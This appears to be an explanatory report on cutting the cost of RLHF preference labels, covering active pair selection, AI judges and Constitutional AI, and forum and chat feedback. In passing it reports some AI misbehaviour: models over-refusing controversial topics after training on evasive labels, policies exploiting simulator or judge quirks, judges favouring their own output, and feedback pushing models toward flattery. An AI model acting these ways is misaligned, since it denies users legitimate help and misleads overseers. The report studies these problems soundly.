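Any such rule depends on a good estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared ways to make that estimate and found that the choice of starting model matters. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose language models, and would probably have done better with models already tuned to score answers.

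### A tenfold saving

The largest reported saving comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In earlier work, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had used uncertainty to choose comparisons for a reward model, but left the language model itself unchanged. The 2026 study trained both. It compared four ways of training Gemma, a Google language model, in a version with 9 billion parameters:

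- **Offline.** The system collects every label on the starting model's answers before any training.
- **Periodic.** The system collects 25,600 labels at a time on the latest policy's answers. After each round it retrains both models from their starting points on all the labels so far.
- **Online.** The system updates both models after every 64 labels. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the labeller compares two of them picked at random.
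- **Information-directed exploration.** This works like the online version, except that the labeller compares the two answers whose result is most uncertain.

To estimate uncertainty, the researchers attached 100 small networks to the reward model, increasing its size by well under 5%. Each network combines a random part that never changes with a part that learns from the labels. Their predictions converge on familiar kinds of answers but still vary widely on unfamiliar ones. Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs, and the system picks the pair with the highest variance across the 100 predictions.

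In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a model could learn nothing from a label on that pair. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers.

A second change stopped the policy from collapsing. Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then get rapidly worse. Here, each answer in a pair receives a training signal equal to its predicted chance of winning minus one half. If the reward model gives A a 60% chance, A's signal is +0.10 and B's is −0.10. The researchers added a small positive constant to both. With a made-up constant of 0.02, the signals become +0.12 and −0.08. The paper doesn't explain in detail why this works. One plausible reason is that making an answer less likely raises the probability of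 everything else the policy might write, including nonsense, and the constant reduces this effect. A lower learning rate, or going back to an earlier copy of the policy, also avoided the collapse but gave worse results.

The team scored each policy by its win rate, the average probability that its answer would be chosen over the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration reached a win rate that offline training needed more than 200,000 labels to match. Choosing the pairs accounts for only part of this reduction in labels, because the plain online version, which picked its pairs at random, also beat offline training, though by less.

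The online methods need fewer labels but more computing time. For every 64 labels, they generate 16 answers to each of 128 prompts, or 32 answers per label.

### How 10 becomes 1,000

The abstract of the paper projects a much larger gain: a million labels would do the work of a billion collected offline. This comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rate *w* after *n* labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

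At *n* = *a*, the policy wins half its comparisons with the starting model. After that, the share it loses shrinks at a rate set by *b*. With made-up values of *a* = 1,000 and *b* = 0.2, the win rate is 75% at 32,000 labels and 87.5% at about a million, because each 32-fold increase in labels halves the remaining losses. If *b* is 0.1, halving them takes a 1,024-fold increase. If a method has a higher *b*, its lead therefore grows as labels accumulate.

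If the gain is 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million, as reported, the exploration method's *b* must be about 2.2 times the offline method's. The projected gain at a million labels is very sensitive to this ratio. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain would be about 230.

The team measured the tenfold saving, but the thousandfold saving is a guess about how two curves would continue beyond the data. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, so a billion offline labels is 5,000 times more than the team tested. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If either one levels off first, as several methods in the previous section did, the projection fails.

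### What the simulator leaves out

All the labels in the experiment came from a reward model rather than from people. This reward model was trained on real human choices and based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model. It scored both answers, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and drew a choice at random with that probability. The labels therefore contained noise, but exactly the kind that the reward model in training assumes. Human labellers also get tired, have different tastes, and miss the same mistakes as one another.

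The same simulator judged the finished policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit one of its quirks would have counted as improved. All four methods had this advantage, but a method that learns the simulator's preferences faster would also find its quirks faster. The researchers used a much larger model as the simulator so that its choices would be too complex for Gemma to copy easily. They think this makes the results more likely to hold for people. That's reasonable, but The Salt's newsletter commentary *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* points out that the whole study rests on one simulator.

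Active selection might also give labellers harder pairs to compare. In the summary project, researchers agreed with each other on 80% of easy pairs but only 65% of hard ones. Under the error model in the previous section, that drop cuts the information in a label from about 0.49 bits to 0.23. If all the selected pairs were that hard, a tenfold saving might shrink to about fivefold, which would still be large.

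Outside researchers can't easily settle these questions by repeating the experiment, because the prompts came from an internal Google collection and some of the details needed to reproduce the work were deliberately left out of the paper.

### Smaller gains and a null result

Asghari and colleagues estimate that choosing comparisons carefully reduced the number needed in earlier studies by a factor of two to five. Other work from 2026 reports mixed results, partly because the best pair to label depends on the model that will be trained on it.

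Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, gave each prompt to 30 language models and used several rules to choose two of the answers for an AI judge to compare. They used the resulting labels to train a reward model and, separately, to train a policy directly with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points, measured by the average of four tests for the policy and by one benchmark for the reward model.

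| How the rule picks two answers | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| The largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large model's answer and a small model's, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain comparisons, an approach similar to the DeepMind method, produced worse policies than random selection and reward models that were about as good. Pairs with a large gap in quality worked far better. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of them beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models gained less and needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full dataset.

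The last row suggests why, because its rule produced the best policy without using any judgements, although one of the four tests accounts for much of its lead. The rule always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. When one answer is much better than the other, the judge's verdict is nearly certain in advance. The policy therefore seems to benefit mostly from clear examples to learn from, and little from the judgement itself. In the DeepMind system, uncertain comparisons are more useful because the labels train a reward model that has to score new answers.

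*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from selection. The researchers trained models of up to 7 billion parameters online with DPO, using AI judges that ranged from a weak classifier to GPT-5. Their rule chose prompts on which the policy was unsure, then pairs of answers with a large predicted gap. It did no better than random choice on win rate, and each cycle of labelling and updating took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, which lost no points on general ability tests during safety training with chosen pairs but lost an average of 9.6 with random pairs, because some runs collapsed.

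This result covers only one selection rule, and the answers all came from one policy, whereas *ActiveUltraFeedback* used thirty models of different sizes. Repeated answers from one policy differ less in quality, so a selection rule has less to choose from.

The most recent of these results is *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), published in November. In this system, a group of reward models votes on the best of 20 answers to each prompt. If the votes are split, the prompt goes to the judge; otherwise the reward models supply the label. On three language models, *AERO* used about half as many judgements as ordinary online DPO and scored higher on a standard chat test. It also needed 30 to 40% fewer judgements than SEA, an earlier active method, but scored clearly higher than SEA on only one of the three models.

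A related approach rewards the policy for writing answers unlike those already compared. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that after three rounds this raised the win rate from 72.5% to 74.1% in one setting and from 91.2% to 92.8% in another.

In these 2026 experiments, reward models or AI judges labelled the chosen comparisons instead of people, except in one coding test, where the labels came from running the programs to see which passed more checks. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested its selection rule partly on existing preference datasets. Such a test can show whether some recorded labels are more useful than others, but not how people would answer questions that a system composes as it learns. The 2017 contractors did label chosen clips, but a program supplied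 the labels for the test of chosen clips against randomly selected ones.

### How long would real people take?

The DeepMind method can't select its next 64 questions until it has learned from the last 64 answers, so with real people the waiting between rounds adds up. Collecting 20,000 labels takes 313 rounds, and collecting a million takes 15,625.

Ten minutes is a reasonable estimate for one round, with five minutes for a typical comparison and five for delivering the answers, waiting for the slowest of 64 labellers and updating the models. At that rate, 20,000 labels take 52 hours of non-stop labelling and a million take about 108 days.

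| Time per round | 20,000 labels | 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 42 minutes | 35 hours |
| 10 minutes | 52 hours | 108 days |
| 30 minutes | 6.5 days | 326 days |
| 1 hour | 13 days | 1.8 years |

Hiring more people doesn't shorten this, because only 64 of them can work at once. Offline labelling has no such limit. According to Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019), OpenAI needed about 5,000 labels an hour for Ziegler and colleagues' online experiments, each returned within 30 minutes. At that pace, 200,000 offline labels would take 40 hours. Active selection would need a tenth as many labels but finish 12 hours later. With longer texts, labelling offline at the same pace would require more than 400 people working at once, but it is easier for a vendor to find them than to make each person read faster. For a small or medium-sized project, active selection therefore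 needs fewer labels but more time. At the largest scale it would still save both labels and time, since a billion offline labels would take 23 years at 5,000 an hour.

Using fewer labels saves substantial money even if labellers are paid while they wait. At $3.13 each, 200,000 labels cost $626,000 and 20,000 cost $62,600. Labellers who judge for five minutes in every ten would also have to be paid for the other five, which raises the cost of the 20,000 labels to about $125,000. Keeping 64 places filled day and night would take about 270 full-time workers.

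Larger rounds would be the simplest remedy. With 640 labels per round, collecting a million would take 11 days. But the system would choose 640 questions before learning from any of the answers, and many of the questions might be similar. Asghari and colleagues report results for rounds of 64 and 25,600 labels, but nothing in between, so it is unknown how much a moderate increase would worsen the results.

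Fast rounds would also bring back the quality problems that Ziegler and colleagues had. Scale AI normally had several people check each task, but had to return OpenAI's labels after only one person had seen them. It relied instead on hidden test questions, made from tasks on which trusted labellers nearly all agreed. In one project the most descriptive text was usually also the longest, so labellers could pass the tests by always picking the longest option, and Scale AI had to add questions where that failed. Active selection would make these tests less informative, because the test questions have obvious answers and the comparisons it selects may not.

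Some companies are trying to remove the delay. The Swiss start-up Rapidata shows short feedback tasks to app users in place of video adverts. It can collect 1.5 million judgements an hour, according to VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days*. Rapidata's *Online RLHF* page advertises training steps of 3 to 8 seconds with people in the loop. Both figures are the company's own. Its example is image generation, where a person can choose at a glance, but reading two 300-word answers takes longer than eight seconds.

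Active selection would save the most money on expert labels, which are also the slowest to collect. At $169 per label, cutting 200,000 labels to 20,000 would save about $30 million. But if each comparison takes an hour, collecting 20,000 labels in 313 rounds of up to 64 would take nearly eight working weeks, and 64 qualified experts would have to be available at the same hours throughout.

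## Can AI models supply the preference labels?

For ordinary chat and summaries, AI models can supply most of the labels, at about a hundredth of the price of human ones. In early tests, people liked models trained on AI labels about as much as those trained on human labels. But an AI judge tends to repeat the same mistakes, and developers still pay people to identify them.

The argument for AI labels is that they cost less and arrive faster than human ones. A language model can read two answers in seconds, at any hour, and the developer can run thousands of copies at once. An AI judge can therefore keep up with a policy that changes every few minutes, which would otherwise take 64 labellers on duty around the clock.

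*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to use AI labels. When a developer changes its mind about how a model should behave, it has to collect new human labels, but it can give an AI judge new instructions and repeat the labelling. The Anthropic team also pointed out that RLHF already relied partly on AI supervision, because its training signal comes from a reward model and not directly from people. They expected AI to match or outperform people at more and more tasks, and wanted to supervise such systems with less but higher-quality human input. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, adds that cheap AI feedback opened RLHF to many people who could not afford human labels.

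### How an AI judge labels a pair

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google describe a simple way to get preference labels from a model. The developer writes a prompt with instructions, the user's question and two answers numbered 1 and 2. The prompt ends with "Preferred Response=", and the judge model predicts the next word. Suppose it gives "1" a probability of 0.54 and "2" a probability of 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words. Dividing each of the two probabilities by their sum, 0.90, gives a preference of 60% for answer 1 and 40% for answer 2.

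The reward model can learn from these percentages directly. Its loss on this pair is

$$-0.6 \ln P(1 \succ 2) - 0.4 \ln P(2 \succ 1)$$

which is lowest when the reward model also gives answer 1 a 60% chance. A single human choice doesn't record how close the decision was. Bai and colleagues got much better results from percentages like these than from treating every AI label as a certain choice.

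The order in which an AI judge sees two answers affects which one it picks. Lee and colleagues showed a judge each pair of summaries twice, swapping the order. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 model picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 18% of pairs. The smallest version did so in 56%. In those cases, the largest model nearly always picked the summary shown first, while the smallest nearly always picked the one shown second. Averaging the two results removes much of the problem. If a summary gets 80% when shown first and 30% when shown second, its label is 55%, so the reward model learns that the pair is close to a tie.

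The wording of the prompt matters too. On summaries, the largest model agreed with human labels 76.1% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary was better. Adding detailed criteria and a request to explain before choosing raised this to 78.0%. That small gain seems to have mattered, since people preferred the resulting policy's summaries to those of a policy trained with the simpler prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. But adding eight worked examples to the detailed criteria alone reduced agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

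### Written principles instead of harm labels

Anthropic replaced its human labels on harm partly because its crowdworkers had tended to reward evasive answers to harmful requests, so models trained on their choices often refused to discuss anything controversial. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for good behaviour, which they called a constitution, and used AI to apply them in two stages.

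In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered harmful requests, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then had the model criticise each answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. The model did this four times per request. The researchers then trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 harmful prompts. Another model picked the better answer according to a randomly chosen principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The team trained a reward model on these AI labels and 135,296 human labels on helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual. People still wrote about 42,000 of the harmful prompts and a few worked examples, but they gave no labels on harm.

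Crowdworkers judged the finished model less harmful than one trained on human harm labels, and it was almost never evasive. This result doesn't isolate the effect of using AI judges instead of human ones, because the instructions to crowdworkers also changed. In the final test, the team told them to prefer answers that engaged with the request over equally harmless ones that avoided it. The workers who supplied the older human labels had no such instruction. New human labels might have worked just as well, but at $3.13 each, 182,831 labels would have cost about $570,000.

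AI labels did not prevent over-optimisation. With too much training, the model became harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or told them "you are valid, valued, and cared for" whatever they had asked. Anthropic's earlier models, trained on human labels, had developed a similar habit of recommending therapy. With AI labels, the researchers could rewrite the principles to discourage such reactions, and that seemed to help.

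When the team asked the judge to reason in writing, the reasoning usually ended by naming one of the options, so the judge's probabilities came out close to 0% or 100% even on doubtful pairs. The team got better results by limiting the probabilities used as labels to between 40% and 60%, which let the reward model learn which option was preferred without the false certainty.

### The first direct comparison

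Lee and colleagues replaced the human labellers with an AI model but kept the standard of judgement, which Constitutional AI had also changed. They had the largest PaLM 2 relabel existing pairs of Reddit summaries and of responses from Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations. They then trained one set of small policies on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and asked people to evaluate the answers.

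| What people judged | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful answers: preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When people compared the two policies directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers, a tie in both cases. The adjustment for length matters because training on either human or AI labels made the summaries longer. The starting model's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 161 after training on human labels and 164 after training on AI labels.

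The reward model trained on AI labels correctly predicted people's choices between summaries 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. The gap was wider on helpfulness, at 67.8% to 76.0%. Yet the finished policies were equally good. The reward models were tested on labels from the same source as the human training data, which probably gave the models trained on human labels an advantage that did not carry over to the policies.

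Some of the evidence for the AI judge is weaker than it looks. Lee and colleagues compare its 78% agreement on summaries with the 73 to 77% they report for human labellers. But they tested the judge only on pairs where the human labeller was highly confident, and people also agree more often on easy pairs. The policies were small models from 2023, and the evaluators judged short texts that needed no special expertise. The experiment shows that AI labels can replace human ones for this kind of work, but not whether they can for a legal brief.

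Labels from a weak judge also worked surprisingly well. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, but the policy trained on its labels beat the starting model 68% of the time. After the length adjustment, that policy did exactly as well as the one trained with the largest judge. This may be because a policy at this level can improve with only a rough indication of which answers are better.

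The team also tried doing without a reward model. The judge scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the policy trained on those scores, so it didn't depend on old labels that could become outdated. With the smallest PaLM 2 as judge, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from the reward-model version 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. However, the judge still overrates some answers, and a policy trained on its scores for long enough can presumably learn to produce them.

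### What an AI label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of an AI label from GPT-4's prices in 2023. The judge read about 830 tokens and wrote 61, and it did so twice to cancel out the effect of order:

$$2 \times (830 \times \$0.00003 + 61 \times \$0.00006) \approx \$0.06$$

A human label for the same 304 words cost about $0.67 at the rates of Google's annotation service, roughly 11 times as much as an AI label. Neither cost includes training labellers or setting up the AI system.

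Better models now cost less. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends for the most difficult tasks. At those prices, the same label costs about 1.8 cents. Lambert puts an AI label at less than a cent, using the older GPT-4o as an example, and a human label at $1 to more than $10. A human label therefore costs at least 100 times as much as an AI label, up from about 11 times, partly because AI prices have fallen and partly because the human labels that developers buy now take longer.

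A judge that reasons at length costs more. If Fable 5.2 writes 2,000 tokens before each of its two decisions, the label costs 17 cents, about a twentieth of the $3.13 for a human label. If it compares two 50,000-token reports and writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning for each decision, the label costs $3.20, compared with $169 for an hour of an expert's time. Without the long reasoning, a million simple labels would cost $18,000 from Fable 5.2, compared with $3.1 million from people.

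The price of AI labels therefore hardly matters to any developer that can afford to train a model, but it is harder to tell whether the labels are right.

### Mistakes that don't average out

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisier but less biased than AI preference data. Random errors cancel out as the developer collects more labels, but biased errors don't, because they lean in the same direction.

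A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the short answer is really better in 60% of pairs and the long one in the other 40%. Human labellers make random mistakes on 16% of pairs. The AI judge makes no random mistakes, but it likes length too much, and chooses the long answer in a quarter of the pairs where the short one is better. That makes it wrong on 15% of all pairs, so it is slightly more accurate than a person. The shares of labels that favour the short answer are

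$$\text{people: } 0.6 \times 0.84 + 0.4 \times 0.16 = 56.8\% \qquad \text{AI: } 0.6 \times 0.75 = 45\%$$

The developer can spend about $10,000 on either kind of label, at $3.13 for a human one and one cent for an AI one.

| | 3,000 human labels | 1,000,000 AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $9,390 | $10,000 |
| Correct labels | 84% | 85% |
| Labels that favour the short answer | 56.8% | 45.0% |
| Margin of error (95%) | ±1.8 points | ±0.1 points |

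The human labels show that short answers are usually better, though they understate the difference. The AI labels lead to the wrong conclusion, and their tiny margin of error makes it look certain. Ten million AI labels would shrink the margin further but would not change the 45%. If a reward model can learn only length from these AI-labelled pairs, it will score long answers higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, and reinforcement learning will then make the policy's answers longer.

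With a milder bias, the AI labels would be more useful than the human ones. If the judge wrongly chose the long answer in a tenth of the pairs where the short one was better, 54% of its labels would still correctly favour short answers, and a million labels could cover far more subjects than 3,000 human labels. The danger therefore comes from biases strong enough to reverse a preference, and the judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal them.

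Human labellers can also share biases, which the example leaves out. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers rewarded summaries that copied whole sentences, and Anthropic's labellers rewarded evasive answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is still a useful generalisation.

Asking the same AI judge repeatedly seems to be a poor substitute for asking several people. In the summary project of Stiennon and colleagues, a majority vote of three people was more reliable than one person's choice. Lee and colleagues averaged their AI judge's decisions over 16 separately generated explanations, and its agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. The randomness may have made each explanation worse, so this doesn't prove that the judge's errors were all shared across its answers.

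### Do AI judges favour their own work?

AI judges often prefer their own answers, but a strong model's answer may simply be better. Researchers can separate the two explanations by using questions with known correct answers, or by controlling for quality in other ways. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which the preference persisted after controlling for quality. It also mentions the less worrying possibility that a model writes in a certain style because it rates that style highly.

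Whatever the cause, a policy that learns from such a judge will drift towards the judge's style, whether or not users like it. The risk is probably greatest when the judge and the policy are versions of the same model, because they are likely to have the same gaps in knowledge, so the judge will miss the policy's mistakes.

Better models do not automatically solve this. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025) found that stronger models were better judges overall but overestimated their own accuracy. Their judgements also worsened more when their own answer was wrong. Altering the answers to disguise their source made the judges more accurate, although some kinds of alteration didn't help.

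Even the newest models fall short of skilled people on some tasks, which may limit how well they can judge such work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. But Hong tested how well the models did the work, and a model may be able to recognise a good report that it couldn't have written.

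### Combining human and AI labels

Simply adding AI labels to human ones may not improve the trained model. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both sets of labels for the same summaries, and the resulting policy was no better than one trained on the human labels alone. They suggested using far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then having people compare the improved policy's answers.

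*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a much larger system, in which people guide and test the AI judges. The team, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, collected preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Human annotators carefully checked a small set. A group of AI models then labelled other pairs, using prompts that included similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human labels.

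The test results determined what the AI models labelled next. For each human-checked pair, the system fetched similar pairs from the pool. It fetched eight if the reward model gave the correct answer a probability *p* of 50% or less. Otherwise it fetched 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up, which comes to four pairs at 60% and one at 90%. Most new labels therefore went to the kinds of comparison that the reward model got wrong. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

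No people took part in the second stage. The team used the best reward model from the first stage, and another trained only on human-checked pairs, to sort tens of millions more. They kept pairs where the reward model's prediction matched the existing label with high confidence, and had AI models recheck doubtful ones. Of the 40 million pairs, 26 million went into training.

A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on this data averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks. Used directly as judges, GPT-4o averaged 70.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 70.8%, about the same as a Skywork model with only 0.6 billion parameters (70.9%). The gap was smaller on a benchmark of real human preferences, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.6% and GPT-4o 67.7%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The result still shows that a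 small amount of careful human work can guide the labelling of a very large dataset by AI.

In *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) filter the answers before people label any of them, so labellers spend less time on pairs that would add little to the dataset.

A developer can also divide the pairs between people and AI. Lambert cites research, including Miranda and colleagues' *Hybrid Preferences*, in which the best results on a broad range of tests came from sending a set of difficult pairs to people and most of the others to AI. Suppose people label 10,000 of 100,000 pairs at $3.13 each and Fable 5.2 labels the rest at 1.8 cents each. The labels would cost about $33,000, compared with $313,000 if people labelled every pair.

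It is hard to tell which pairs need a human label. A developer can send people the pairs on which the judge is uncertain, but the judge in the example above, which favours long answers, would choose them with full confidence, so its worst mistakes would never reach a human. A developer can guard against this by also sending people a random sample of pairs. A few hundred human labels on pairs the judge had already labelled would usually reveal a bias of that size, for less than $2,000.

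### Why do developers still buy human labels?

According to Lambert, academic studies find that AI preference data performs about as well as human data, yet leading AI companies still regard their human data as a major competitive advantage. He notes that nobody has properly studied why. Human data may give a company finer control over its model's personality or how it behaves in a real product, and the academic tests may not measure either. Companies may also overvalue data they have spent so much to collect. Lambert advises beginners to try AI feedback first, but expects larger projects to add human feedback eventually.

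A clearer reason to keep human labellers is that people are needed to check the AI judge. A second AI judge may share the first one's bias, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the labels are right. Even the studies that replaced human training labels used people to test whether the replacement had worked. Bai and colleagues collected 18,409 human comparisons to test 24 versions of their models, about a tenth of the number of AI labels on harm. Lee and colleagues obtained about 18,000 human ratings for their evaluation. They also warn that AI labels can pass the judge's biases on to the trained model, and argue that in fields such as medicine and law, human experts trained for the task should set the standard.

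The number of human labels needed to check an AI judge doesn't depend on how many pairs it has labelled. If the judge agrees with people about 80% of the time, roughly 1,500 randomly chosen pairs will measure that rate to within two percentage points, whether the full dataset contains 100,000 pairs or 100 million. But an overall average can hide a serious weakness in a particular subject, so the developer needs a separate sample for each subject. Twenty subjects would take 30,000 labels, which cost $94,000 at $3.13 each and $5.1 million at the expert rate of $169. The developer also has to repeat the check as the policy improves, because the judge then has to label kinds of answers it hasn't been tested on.

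## Can feedback that people already give be used instead?

Feedback that people give for their own reasons can reduce the number of labels a developer has to buy, but so far it works best alongside paid labels. People vote on forum posts, thank a chatbot or complain to it, and keep or delete the code it writes. These signals far outnumber paid labels, but they tend to favour answers that please people straight away, so a developer who relies on them too heavily can end up with a model that flatters its users.

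### Turning forum votes into comparisons

Readers of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange vote answers up or down, so a question with two answers already resembles a comparison. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave each answer a score of

$$\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$$

rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. They then picked two answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. For example, an accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 3 + 1 = 4. It loses to an unaccepted answer with 31 upvotes, which scores 5. It ties with an unaccepted answer that has 15, so that pair gives no label.

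This produced 5.8 million pairs. The Anthropic team added 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments and 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia, where an editor had reversed suspected vandalism and the restored text counted as the better version. They used all the pairs for an extra stage of training, after ordinary pretraining and before training on labels made for a particular task. The extra stage clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters when the final task had only 500 labelled pairs, but it helped less when the task had 5,000. Most of the final tasks tested ethics or common sense, and only one, the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, used people's preferences between answers.

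The models seem to have learned from the votes a general sense of good and bad answers more than a precise ranking. Training worked better when the team split each pair into two examples, with the winner marked as good and the loser as bad. Compared with keeping the ranking, this added about 5 percentage points of accuracy with 500 labelled pairs and 2 points with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model has to unlearn part of a forum's ranking when the next task has different standards.

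Vote counts also depend on timing, because an early comment has longer to collect votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues released in 2023, therefore includes a pair of Reddit comments only if the later one has the higher score. If an early comment has 40 points and a later one has 90, readers presumably preferred the later one, since it got more points in less time. If the scores are reversed, the early comment's lead may come from exposure alone, so the researchers leave the pair out. The dataset contains 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits, or discussion groups, on subjects from baking to legal advice.

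The rule doesn't remove every distortion. *Is sorting method considered during data collection?* (2023) explains that people are more likely to upvote a comment that already has a high score, an effect as high as 25 to 32% in earlier research. The later comment must have overtaken the earlier one despite this, but the size of its final lead means less than it seems to. The more popular comment also isn't necessarily more accurate.

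### Which abilities improve with more votes?

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, about 20 times the number of publicly available human comparisons of AI answers. The team, mostly from the Chinese company Alibaba, first compared three forums by training the same model on 800,000 pairs from each. On the RewardBench test, the model scored 84.4% with Stack Exchange data, 77.0% with Reddit data and 69.0% with Quora data. Using pairs from only Stack Exchange's mathematics board lowered the score only slightly, to 83.3%. The Stanford team, however, warns that a model trained on cooking questions will do poorly on questions about cars. The Stanford team used older and smaller models, which may be why its training transferred less well between subjects.

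The Alibaba team then trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on the full dataset and tested them as the number of pairs grew.

| What the test measured | Effect of more forum pairs |
|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and irrelevant or incomplete answers | Improvement at every model size |
| Picking the correct answer in mathematics, code and science | Steady improvement for the largest model, mixed results for the 7-billion-parameter one, none for the smallest |
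| Matching people's or GPT-4's preferences between answers | No steady improvement at any size |

Length partly explains the last result. Early in training, a model chose correctly in 82% of the pairs where forum users had preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% of those where they had preferred the shorter one. The second figure kept rising while the first held steady, so the models came to rely less on length. This puts them at a disadvantage on some of the preference tests, which reward long answers. But adjusting the scores for length and formatting didn't make the extra data useful on these tests, and the researchers don't settle why. Stack Exchange readers may want different things than people who chat with an AI do.

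Forum votes were more useful as preparation for training on ordinary labels. A 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 7,000 pairs from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 matched the choices of Chatbot Arena voters 64.8% of the time. Training it on forum votes first raised this to 66.7%. Training on 800,000 preference pairs without forum votes gave 68.1%, so the forum votes closed more than half of the gap between the small and large datasets. On a coding test, training on forum votes first raised the score with the small dataset from 60.8% to 69.3%. With the large dataset, it added only 1.3 points on that test and 0.8 on the Arena votes, so developers with few labels gain the most.

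### Thumbs, hearts and complaints

Forum users vote on text that other people wrote, whereas chatbot users react to the current model's answers. Some products have users compare outputs directly. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers side by side, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures for each request. Lambert notes that companies train on such choices, but the two ChatGPT answers in his example are so similar that choosing between them would provide little information.

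Most feedback concerns a single answer, and much of it has to be found in the text of the conversation. A user may write "that's wrong" or ask the same question again in different words. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) counted 101 such cases in 300 conversations and describes an automatic method that extracted more than 170,000 cases from a million conversations.

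In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model entirely on feedback of this kind. They had an AI model sort users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, by the opinion they expressed of the previous answer. In a sample of 10,000, 82% expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. To find more positive examples, the team counted relevant follow-up questions as a sign of interest. They discarded the neutral messages and rated the rest from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction), which left 186,000 labelled answers.

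The labels don't form pairs, so the reward model learns to predict how likely an answer is to exceed each of levels 1, 2 and 3. The answer's score is 1 plus the sum of these three probabilities. If an answer has a 90% chance of exceeding level 1, 60% of exceeding level 2 and 20% of exceeding level 3, it scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.7. The developer can then compare any two answers by their scores.

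The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on a hard test in which style and length are misleading. The best of the eight conventional reward models in the comparison scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, however, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0%, below all but one of the conventional models. It started from a newer language model than they did, which may explain some of its lead on the hard test.

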